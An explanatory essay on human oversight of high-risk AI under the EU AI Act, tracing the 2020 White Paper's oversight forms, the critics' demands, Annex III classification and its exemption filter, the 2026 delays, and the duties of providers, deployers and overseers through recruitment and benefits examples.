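The strictest form requires a person to review and validate an output before it takes effect. In the Commission's example, only a human might be allowed to reject an application for social security benefits. A caseworker who reads the file can catch a mistake before it harms the applicant. But if only rejections go to a human, nobody checks whether an award is too low. The caseworker is also unlikely to notice a fault that shows up only across many files, such as a higher rejection rate for one group of claimants.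 She may also miss a mistake if she isn't given the information that would reveal it. A Robodebt officer who saw only the averaged income would have had no reason to doubt the debt.

Review afterwards lets the output take effect at once, as long as a person can check it later. In the Commission's example, an AI system may refuse someone a credit card, but human review must be possible. Reviewers can concentrate on disputed cases, and the person who complains often knows something that isn't in the file, perhaps that an unpaid debt belongs to someone with the same name. But this form of oversight misses mistakes that affect people who don't complain, including those who don't know they can. It also misses mistakes in the applicant's favour, because applicants rarely contest an approval.

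BEUC wanted more than the possibility of a review. It said consumers should be able to reach a person who can explain the decision, with enough human oversight to get it checked and corrected in time. The time available depends on the decision, since most people can wait a month more easily for a credit card than for benefits. Gasparotti and colleagues made a similar distinction, arguing that an output that could cause death should not take effect without human approval, while redress afterwards might be enough for other uses.

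With live monitoring, someone watches the system at work and can step in or switch it off. The Commission's example is a stop button in a driverless car, for when a human judges that the car is not operating safely. This works for failures that a person can see in time to react. A person in a car may have only a second or two. Someone who monitors a decision system has longer, but may not be able to see the failure. Suppose a bank's system correctly refuses 6,000 of 20,000 applicants, and a fault makes it wrongly refuse another 200. The refusal rate rises from 30% to 31%, which looks like normal weekly variation. Stopping a system can also do harm, because a car that halts on a motorway is a hazard, and people don't get their benefits while the system that pays them is off.

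People can also build limits into the system at the design stage. A driverless car could stop when visibility is so low that its sensors become less reliable, or always keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front. Such limits work at machine speed and do not depend on human attention. Similarly, a university could program its system to pass any transcript in an unfamiliar format to a member of staff without scoring it. But designers can set limits only for dangers they have thought of, and a car will not stop for fog that it fails to detect.

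A design limit may not be oversight at all, since nobody has to be watching when the car stops. It is closer to oversight if someone keeps revising the limit, as in Baum and Laux's anticipatory involvement.

The four forms miss different mistakes, so a careful deployer would combine them. A benefits agency could have caseworkers approve rejections, let claimants appeal against the amount of an award, and have an analyst compare results between groups. The Commission did not say which combination a given use would need. Its examples suggest that refusing a benefit calls for more protection than refusing a credit card, but it gave no general rule for deciding other cases, such as exam grades.

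Under the 2019 guidelines, a human in command could decide not to use AI in a particular situation, whereas the four forms all assume that someone has already decided to use it. Among the Commission's critics, the EDPS wanted public authorities and companies to consider case by case whether AI was the best option, and Access Now wanted public buyers to compare AI with solutions that don't use it.

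### How education came onto the list

The White Paper mostly presents education as something AI will improve. The European Commission hoped AI would cut the cost of public services, including education. It planned to make better use of "learning and predictive analytics" in education and training, to teach people about AI at every level, and to attract the best professors to new master's programmes. It did not name education as a high-risk sector, either in its main examples or in the footnote on the public sector.

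This did not rule out education, because the Commission listed sectors only as examples. It had not named finance either, yet its credit card case comes from that sector. Still, a university that read the White Paper in February 2020 would have found little to suggest that the new law would require human oversight of its admissions software.

Members of the European Parliament saw a problem sooner. By April 2020 the Parliament's culture and education committee was working on an opinion on the ethical issues AI raises in those fields, according to the monitoring site Parltrack. The same procedure led to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which the legal affairs committee completed on 8 October.

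The European Parliament adopted its resolution on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The resolution called on the Commission to propose a comprehensive law. Its annex listed education as a high-risk sector and the grading and assessment of students as a high-risk use, but did not mention admissions by name.

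The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, now listed education and vocational training among the high-risk areas, and they remain in today's Annex III. According to a summary by EUROGIP (2021), a French body concerned with occupational risks, they were included because AI in this area may determine a person's access to education and their career, as when it marks exams. The proposal went further than Parliament's annex because it covered systems that decide who gets into an institution as well as those that assess students.

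The order of events suggests that Parliament influenced the Commission, but does not prove it. The Commission could have reached the same result from its own second test, since a rejection from university significantly affects someone's life and only the sector test had excluded such decisions.

### What the critics got

Several critics objected to the consequences of the two tests as well as their wording. The EDPS called the approach "all or nothing", because a use just below the threshold would bring no new duties. The GDPR, by contrast, imposes some duties on all processing of personal data and more as the risk rises. BEUC wanted duties for AI to rise with risk in a similar way, with a ban on uses at the highest level of risk.

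Access Now wanted anyone who develops or deploys an AI system to show first, through a human rights impact assessment, that the system does not violate human rights. It distrusted a rigid line between high and low risk, partly because the GDPR lets organisations judge for themselves whether their processing is risky enough to need an assessment. An organisation that ignores a risk can therefore avoid having to assess it.

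Gasparotti and colleagues took the opposite view. They thought strict duties for low-risk systems could be disproportionate and would harm European start-ups. They also thought that automating tedious work would bring less benefit if companies always had to guarantee human oversight. This is a good argument against requiring a human overseer for every spam filter, but a weaker one against the basic safeguards the EDPS wanted for all AI, such as documentation and openness about a system's purpose, which would usually cost much less.

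The EDPS also pointed to automation bias, a risk the Commission had left out. This was a serious omission for a plan that relied on human oversight.

The 2021 proposal met some of these demands.

| Demand | Who made it | The April 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the sector test | BEUC; EDPS in part | Largely met: a list of specific uses, grouped in eight areas, replaced the two tests |
| Define high risk more precisely | Gasparotti and colleagues, BEUC | Largely met by the same list |
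| Take account of automation bias | EDPS | Met: overseers had to be able to stay aware of it |
| Ban the most harmful uses | EDPS, BEUC, Access Now | Partly met: bans on some manipulative AI, on social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, on live facial recognition by police in public places |
| Set up public registers | Access Now | Partly met: a public EU database in which providers had to register most of the listed systems |
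| Impose basic duties on all AI | EDPS, BEUC | Not met, apart from a duty of transparency for chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems |
| Require an impact assessment for every system | Access Now, EDPS | Not met |
| Let people object to automated decisions beyond the limits of Article 22 | BEUC | Not met |

The Commission did more for critics who wanted a better definition of high risk than for those who wanted rights for the people affected. Under the proposal, a rejected student could expect someone to oversee the system, but she would have no right to speak to that person.

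The list of uses also dealt with Access Now's worry about self-assessment, because a listed system was high-risk whatever its provider thought. Article 6(3) of the final Act gave providers back some discretion by exempting listed systems that do not materially influence a decision.

The 2021 proposal dropped the list of four forms of oversight but kept the stop button, which an overseer had to be able to use. Remote biometric identification was the only use for which it required a human to approve an output before it took effect. It required oversight of AI systems that decide on social benefits, but it did not require a human to approve each rejection, although the Commission had used such a rejection a year earlier as an example of a decision that only a human should make.

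## Which uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

Under the AI Act, a benefits agency owes its claimants human oversight only if its AI system is high-risk. Article 6 sets out how to decide this, and it can be read as a series of questions:

1. Is it an AI system? If not, the Act does not apply.
2. Is it a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, or a safety component of one? If so, it is high-risk.
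3. Does its intended purpose appear in Annex III? If not, it is not high-risk.
4. Does it profile people? If so, it is high-risk.
5. Does one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3), known as the filter, apply? If not, it is high-risk.

The most detailed guidance on these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft came out on 19 May, but the guidelines were due on 2 February, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

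The Commission took comments on its draft guidelines for classifying high-risk AI systems until 23 July and had apparently not adopted a final version by early December 2026. Its help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still describes the text as a draft. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, said in July that the final version was expected by the end of the year.

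### AI systems and regulated products

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Plenty of software that makes decisions about people does not do this. Robodebt's income averaging followed a rule that people had written out in full, so the Act would probably not have covered it, despite the harm it did. Because the definition depends on the technique a system uses, an agency that refuses benefits with a crude formula may have fewer duties under the Act than one that uses a good model.

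The Act bans some AI systems rather than classing them as high-risk. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

Article 6(1) mainly covers physical products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the text on EUR-Lex, a system that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

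That exception matters for products such as a household gas appliance that uses AI to optimise combustion, an example from the draft guidelines described by Secure Privacy. The manufacturer may sell the AI as a way to save fuel, but the Commission considers it high-risk because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. The draft predates the amendment, but the AI should still count as high-risk, because the danger comes from its failure. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

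Loans, jobs and benefits are not products with a safety certificate, so for most decisions about people the answer depends on Annex III.

### The eight areas of Annex III

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping the water or electricity supply safe |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding on admissions |
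| Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment | Selecting job applicants |
| Essential private and public services and benefits | Evaluating eligibility for benefits or a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges |

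Each area in Annex III has its own list of uses, and a system is high-risk under the annex only if its use is listed. The European Commission can add uses later. In the Commission's examples, software that evaluates a claim for housing is listed, but software that only works out which office should handle the claim is not. Comparing a traveller's face with a criminal database is also listed, but comparing it with the photo in her own passport is not.

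In lending, the list covers AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of people but not of companies. The Commission reads it as covering only essential services, which include mortgages and ordinary loans but not premium credit cards or travel loans. On that reading, the White Paper's example of a refused credit card would be high-risk only if the card counted as essential.

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system can be high-risk before anyone uses it. Relying on the provider's description gives providers a reason to describe their products modestly. It also creates a particular problem for general-purpose products, such as a chatbot that can draft a speech or assess a benefits claim equally well.

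The Commission treats such a product as intended for high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. The exclusion has to be clear in all the materials, including the marketing, so a ban in the terms of service is not enough if the website shows a council clerk using the product to assess claims.

On this reading, a provider that puts a good chatbot on the market without excluding any uses has marketed a high-risk system, because the chatbot can do many of the tasks in Annex III. The Court might reject this reading. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, and it has a separate term for foreseeable misuse. The Commission comes close to merging the two when it gives weight to uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". Still, the alternative would let a company profit from high-risk uses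 while disclaiming them in small print.

If a provider consistently excludes benefits decisions from its product's intended uses and an agency uses the product for them anyway, the agency may become the provider under Article 25 and take on a provider's duties.

### Why a human reviewer does not change the answer

According to the Commission, a system can be high-risk even if an official makes the final decision. Whether a use is on the list depends on the system's purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. For example, the Commission treats as high-risk a system that recommends whether a person should receive unemployment benefit, how much and for how long, even though a case handler decides.

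This rule makes sense because if adding an overseer took a system out of the high-risk class, the Article 14 duty to have one would disappear, along with the duties on data quality, accuracy and record-keeping. An agency could then cut the overseer's time to a minute per file without breaking Article 14.

Human involvement matters a little at a later stage, when a provider may cite the official's role as evidence that the system's own task is minor enough for the filter to apply.

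### Profiling closes the filter

Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as ability, reliability or behaviour. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its role.

A system profiles someone when it makes some judgement or prediction about them, so sorting people by age or height need not be profiling. A customs system that predicts which shipments break import rules isn't profiling, because it evaluates goods. A system may also profile someone other than the applicant. The Commission describes a tool that checks recruitment decisions for departures from company policy. The tool might have qualified for the filter, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

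The filter would not exempt most systems that score applicants, because a score for a person's reliability or likely performance is an evaluation of that person. In practice, it mainly exempts tools that handle documents.

### The filter's four conditions

A provider needs to meet only one of the four conditions. The Commission thinks there is no further test of whether the system is dangerous, but it reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the filter's purpose, which is to exempt systems that do not materially influence a decision.

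The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. Turning scanned pages into text, putting documents into fixed folders and finding duplicates all qualify, and spotting an incomplete form and sending it back might too. Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because the official may never look properly at those labelled "less useful".

A system can also qualify for the exemption by improving the result of work that a person has already finished. It could polish the wording of a decision letter or point out a contradiction in it. It must not produce a substantially different answer or change anyone's legal or economic position.

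Under the third condition, a system may look for patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. A benefits office could use one to find out whether its staff have treated similar claims differently. Unlike the other conditions, this one allows the system to lead to a changed decision, but only after proper human review. According to the Commission, the reviewer must consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the system's output. The system must also explain any discrepancy it flags.

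The last condition covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing or searching files before the assessment begins. A recommendation on a specific case does not qualify, although suppliers of advisory systems would most like to use this condition and a recommendation could be said to prepare a decision. The task must prepare the assessment, and a recommendation already contains one. The Commission therefore accepts only general input. A tool may show a case handler the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, but not how they apply to the claimant.

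A case handler who is shown the rule on sickness benefit still has to work out whether the claimant meets it. If the system shows "refuse" instead, she needs a reason to depart from that answer, which is where automation bias begins. The Commission makes the same distinction for chatbots. A chatbot that tells her the claimant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the claim is high-risk, even though she remains responsible for the decision.

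### One benefits case with two outcomes

Suppose an agency that pays sickness benefit buys software to summarise claimants' medical reports. The software uses a language model, so it is an AI system, and it is not a regulated product or part of one. It falls within Annex III because officials use it when they decide on a public benefit. It doesn't profile anyone as long as it only condenses what the doctors wrote, so the filter can apply. The summariser is not high-risk, since the Commission treats a very similar tool for healthcare benefits as exempt on the grounds that its task is narrow and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

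Now the supplier adds a feature that flags claims as possibly fraudulent. An official investigates each flagged claim and decides whether there was fraud. The answers to the first three questions stay the same, but the feature probably profiles claimants, since it uses their data to judge how reliable they are. Even if it didn't, it would fail the filter. The Commission considers a fraud flag high-risk because it determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The flag harms a claimant who has to wait two months for money she was entitled to, even if the official eventually clears her.

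The supplier might try to keep the exemption by selling the summariser and the fraud detector as separate products. But if several systems together influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, and a part that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of linked actions. If one agent extracts the dates of an illness, a second compares them with the rules and a third drafts the refusal, the agents have together assessed the claim, even though each task looks clerical on its own.

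A procedural or preparatory tool linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt if it is separable from that system and does not feed it outputs that materially influence the case. This test is hard to apply because files are prepared for use in the next step. A translation tool seems likely to stay exempt if officials read the translations, but less likely if a fraud-detection system processes them.

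The exemption for the summariser is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the case handler reading the report itself, which the provider can recommend but cannot enforce. If the summary omits the one line about a heart condition, the claimant may lose her benefit unless the case handler has read the report. But if he always reads it, the summary saves him little time.

### Who checks the provider's answer

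The provider decides whether the filter applies. If it concludes that its system is exempt, neither it nor the deployer has the duties that Chapter III of the Act imposes on high-risk systems, including human oversight. One objection is that the provider saves money by finding its system exempt. Access Now made a similar complaint about the GDPR in 2020. The deployer also has little reason to challenge the provider's conclusion, since an exemption means less work for it too.

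The terms also leave room for honest mistakes. Secure Privacy cites legal commentary that "material influence" is hard to judge when a support tool is used at a large scale or to shortlist applicants. However, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect.

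Before the system goes on the market, a provider that claims an exemption must write down the system's intended purpose, why it falls within Annex III, which condition exempts it and why, and why it does not profile people. The provider must give this assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, on request. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages deployers to check before they buy. Under Article 80, the authority can evaluate the system and order the provider to bring it into line with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around those rules.

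These safeguards depend on someone becoming suspicious, and the 2026 amendment made that slightly less likely. It kept the registration duty, described in its text as crucial for public accountability, but removed two items from the entry, including a short summary of the provider's reasons. An outsider can still see which of the four conditions a company relies on, but would have to persuade the authority to find out why.

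Approval in advance would be a stronger check, but regulators would have to examine every tool that removes duplicate files, and some countries were late in setting up their regulators. Self-assessment is defensible for such tools. But the public seems to gain little from keeping the provider's reasons out of the database, since the provider has to write them down anyway.

### When the rules apply

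The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but there is no such deadline for private companies. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the exemption covers a model of system rather than individual copies, so a company that sells one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Lenders will probably dispute how much retraining counts as a significant change.

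The main argument for the delay is that companies did not have what they needed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. Many countries had not set up the authorities and assessment procedures either, and the Commission's guidelines were late. A company that built its compliance system in early 2026 might have had to rebuild it once the standards appeared. According to IAPP, more than 110 EU businesses lobbied for a two-year pause. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks were pleased with the delay.

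But the people these systems assess must wait longer for the Act's protections, though they had no part in the delays. Companies could have begun testing their systems for errors and training overseers without the standards, which are voluntary, because the Act's requirements have been public since 2024. The transitional rule also extends the delay well beyond 16 months for some systems. Under the old dates, a private lender's system introduced in early 2027 would have had to comply immediately, but now it need not comply until someone redesigns it. A benefits agency's system introduced at the same time has until August 2030.

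Some delay was hard to avoid because the standards and regulators were not yet in place, and rules that nobody can enforce protect few people. But lawmakers could have postponed the compliance date without also moving the cut-off for old systems, which would have avoided exempting a new group of systems. The extra time may not be enough either. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

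## What the AI Act requires of providers, deployers and overseers

For each high-risk system, the AI Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee and the deployer to find suitable people to oversee it. Recruitment is a good example because Annex III lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and applicants usually far outnumber the staff who could read their files.

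*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes how such a system works, drawing on a project with a bank. The software extracts information from CVs and the job description, then turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It scores each applicant by how similar her list is to the one for the job, unless a language model gives the score directly. The software then ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist, and recruiters decide whom to hire.

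Suppose a software company builds a system like this on a language model from an AI lab and sells it to a supermarket chain. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. When 4,000 people apply for jobs as trainee managers, the system shortlists 200 and the recruiters read those applications. A person makes every decision to hire, but the software's shortlist rules out the other 3,800 applicants without anyone having to act. In Baum and Laux's terms, the recruiters are in the loop for the hires and at most on the loop for everyone who missed the shortlist.

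### What the provider has to build

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The article refers to "natural persons", so a second AI system can't be the overseer, though it could suggest files for the human overseer to read. This limit may be hard to enforce. As McClune recounts, the news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that several contractors who grade answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading.

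Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These include rules on training data, record-keeping and accuracy, so the software company can't train its model on unrepresentative CVs and leave the recruiters to correct the results. The company must also plan for foreseeable misuse, such as some busy recruiters treating a low score as a rejection when the scores are only meant to set the order in which applications are read.

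Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, the measures should where appropriate include built-in limits that the system cannot override. The software company could program its system to pass any CV it fails to read to a recruiter, and could instruct the supermarket to read a sample of rejected applications each week. Unlike the built-in limit, which will work for every customer, the weekly sample depends on someone at the supermarket having time for it.

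The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | In the recruitment system | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it handles unusual CV layouts badly, and notices a jump in rejections | How much she has to understand |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She remembers that a low score may colour her reading of a CV | Whether a warning on the screen is enough |
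| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing well in the job | Which explanations the provider must supply |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist | When she ought to do so |
| Intervene or stop the system | She halts the scoring | What happens to applicants in the meantime |

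The requirement on automation bias is weak. A person can know about the bias and still give in to it, and Article 14 does not explicitly require the provider to test whether its warning about the bias has any effect.

In the European Commission's text of Article 14, the overseer must be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A stop button is easier to picture in the White Paper's driverless car than in recruitment software, where a safe state presumably means that unscored applications wait for someone to deal with them. If the software instead rejects all unscored applications on the closing date, stopping it harms the people the overseer wanted to protect.

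The person overseeing a system can understand it only if its provider has described it properly. Article 13 therefore requires instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, how to interpret its output, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for particular groups of people. A recruiter might learn from them that the software often misreads foreign diplomas, and so know to check the rejections of applicants who hold them.

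The software company may not have all this information, because it did not make the language model. Punzi and colleagues consider this the hardest case for compliance. The lab may keep details of its model secret, and even a model that anyone can download is difficult to interpret. Yet the software company must show that the recruitment system it sells meets the high-risk requirements. Punzi and colleagues warn that the employer will then lack information too and may struggle to oversee the system, which ultimately affects the applicants.

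Article 25 partly solves this problem. The software company and the lab must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the lab will provide so that the software company can comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. This strengthens the software company's position in negotiations with a much larger supplier. The agreement can't help with questions that the lab can't answer either, such as why the model gave one applicant 62 and another 71.

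### Two people for a face match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires people to check individual outputs. If a football stadium uses cameras to look for banned fans, it may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed the identification. The rule does not cover a gate that only compares a season-ticket holder's face with the photo on their card.

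The Act requires the two people to confirm a match "separately", and the value of the second check depends largely on how independent their judgements are. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm one in a hundred. But people looking at the same blurred image may well be fooled by the same resemblance, and the second person may trust the first. Recital 73 allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests that automatically logging both confirmations can be enough. Two people could produce those log entries by clicking a few seconds apart, without looking closely at the image.

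EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. These are uses in which a false match can lead to someone's detention, as it did in the Detroit arrest. A police officer searching for an armed man at night may have no trained colleague available, which is a good reason for an exception in emergencies, but the article does not limit the exception to them.

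Police who don't need a second person to confirm a match still have other duties when they search recorded footage for a suspect. Under Article 26, they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. They must also request authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours, unless they are making the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

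### What the employer has to do

Article 26 requires the supermarket to use the recruitment system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter lacks authority if only her manager can put an applicant back on the shortlist, and she lacks support if she has to oversee the system on top of a full-time job. The article doesn't set a minimum number of overseers or hours.

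IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies asked about human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has the training or time to do it. Better evidence would be a record of how many rejected applications the overseer opened, how long she spent on them and how often she changed the result.

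The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty on training. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, which roughly means the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the old duty was unsuitable for some organisations and a burden, especially on smaller ones. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the Commission and national governments must support companies' efforts.

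A lighter duty is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The change has less effect on high-risk systems, because the amendment left Article 26 alone and overseers must still be competent and trained. But Article 26 applies to recruitment systems only from December 2027, whereas Article 4 already applies. Until then, the supermarket must do something to support its recruiters' AI literacy, but Article 4 doesn't require it to make sure they have learned enough to question a score. Even after 2027, the hiring manager who receives the shortlist may get only this support, unless the supermarket also makes him an overseer.

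The supermarket also has duties that concern the system as a whole. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A job description copied from a different post would not meet this requirement. The supermarket must also monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters use it correctly, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. This is one of the few cases in which the Act requires a deployer to stop using a system. The duty falls on the organisation, so a recruiter who discovers that the system ranks women lower may have to persuade a personnel director with 4,000 applications waiting to suspend it.

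A deployer must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant complains after eight months, the supermarket may already have deleted the record of her score.

The supermarket must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system in decisions about them. In the European Commission's text, Article 26 doesn't require it to disclose the score, the reasons for it or the overseer's name, and sets no deadline for the notice. One sentence in the job advertisement might be enough. Article 86 can entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation. If the supermarket also plans to use the software to rank existing staff for promotion, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

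### Assessing the effects on rights

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, in every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. It also applies the duty to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

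An ordinary supermarket therefore doesn't have to assess its recruitment system in this way, but a public hospital that buys the same software does. A private bank has to assess the system that scores its borrowers but usually not the one that scores its job applicants. There is some reason to expect more of public bodies, because they have powers that companies lack and people often can't go elsewhere. But job applicants run the same risk of an unfair rejection whether the employer is public or private.

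The supermarket will probably still need to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to use the information in the provider's instructions when it does so.

The hospital has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe how it will arrange human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. If it has had many applications from nurses who trained abroad, for example, it should consider what happens when the software fails to recognise their qualifications. This is useful because someone has to think about particular applicants before the software rejects any of them.

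However, the hospital only has to describe its oversight, not show that it works. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, even one by the provider, who wants to sell the system and may know little about the hospital's applicants. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't need the authority's approval. Green's proposal would require both evidence that the oversight works and approval in advance.

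Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer may complete parts of the assessment by referring to the relevant parts of its GDPR data protection assessment or copying them in. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, must design its questionnaire to allow this. The hospital therefore doesn't have to describe the same software twice, but it should still check that the copied parts answer the question, since an assessment of how securely it stores CVs won't show whether the ranking is fair.

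### A power to override, but no duty to look

None of these rules requires anyone to read the 3,800 applications that missed the shortlist. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the overseer to override an output, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint a suitable overseer, but neither requires that person to review every case. The two-person rule supports this reading because it presents the check of each identification as an addition to the normal measures, which it would hardly be if Article 14 already required a person to check every output.

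The Act also doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The supermarket may therefore know how often the software is wrong, but not how often errors remain after a recruiter has looked at the result.

Suppose the overseer opens 100 of the rejected applications at random and finds three people who belonged on the shortlist. If the same share holds for all 3,800, there are 114 such people, though a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 25 to 320. She can restore the three she found, but to find the others she would have to read the remaining 3,700 files, which at two minutes each would take more than three weeks of full-time work. She could also halt the system and ask the provider to fix it. Article 14 ensures that she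 can do any of this, but it doesn't set a limit on how many suitable candidates the system may miss.

The Act can also be read more strictly. It requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" and that the overseer be able to "duly monitor" it. An overseer who never sees a rejected application, or has ten seconds for each, can't do either in any ordinary sense. The stricter reading also fits Baum and Laux's account of the overseer as someone prepared to intervene, and seems the better one. It rules out oversight that exists only on paper but would still allow the supermarket to check a well-chosen sample.

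The provider's instructions, which the deployer has to follow, can also create a duty to review individual cases. If the software company writes that a recruiter must read every application before rejecting it, the supermarket has to arrange that. Strict instructions shift responsibility for errors to the customer, but they also make the product less attractive, since the supermarket bought it to avoid reading 4,000 applications. A provider could therefore write instructions that protect it legally but that it expects nobody to follow. Article 22 of the GDPR, where it applies, may require more human involvement than the AI Act does.

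Lena Enqvist, a legal scholar, analysed the draft Act in a 2023 article titled *'Human oversight' in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act: what, when and by whom?* Her three questions are also useful for assessing the final text. Article 14 covers the "what" fairly fully, because it lists the abilities that the overseer needs. It is vaguer about the "when". Oversight takes place while the system is in use, but outside biometric identification the article doesn't specify whether the overseer must be able to act before an output takes effect. For example, a recruiter who reviews last month's rejections is overseeing a system in use, even though the jobs may already be filled.

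The Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to a competent person, but that person doesn't have to be independent of the people who bought the system or who benefit from quick decisions. The supermarket could appoint the manager whose bonus depends on filling posts within a month. His lack of independence might show that he can't oversee the system effectively, but an applicant or a regulator would have to make that argument.

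A regulator will also find it hard to tell good oversight from bad. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the ability to override leaves no trace in the output and tends to decay when the system is good. An inspector can check that the supermarket appointed and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person would notice a mistake. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests that in the meantime a provider could promise by contract to pay if its human backup fails, which would be expensive for a provider that has no backup.

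The promised payment has to be large enough to make up for failures that nobody can prove. If a customer can prove only half of all failures, the payment for each proven one must be twice the loss. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce a payment that high because they regard it as a penalty. Bauer's model shows how such a refusal could keep these promises from becoming common. He knows of no court that has yet accepted maintaining human skills as an interest that justifies a higher payment. These promises would also do little for a rejected applicant, who isn't a party to the contract.

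### Who will settle the details

A technical standard could give companies a way to test whether oversight is "effective". For example, it could require providers to plant known errors in a trial run and measure how many of them recruiters find. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for high-risk systems through a joint committee, but the one on human oversight was still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. A standard would mainly help providers. It could specify what the recruitment software must show the overseer, but the supermarket would still have to give her time to look at it.

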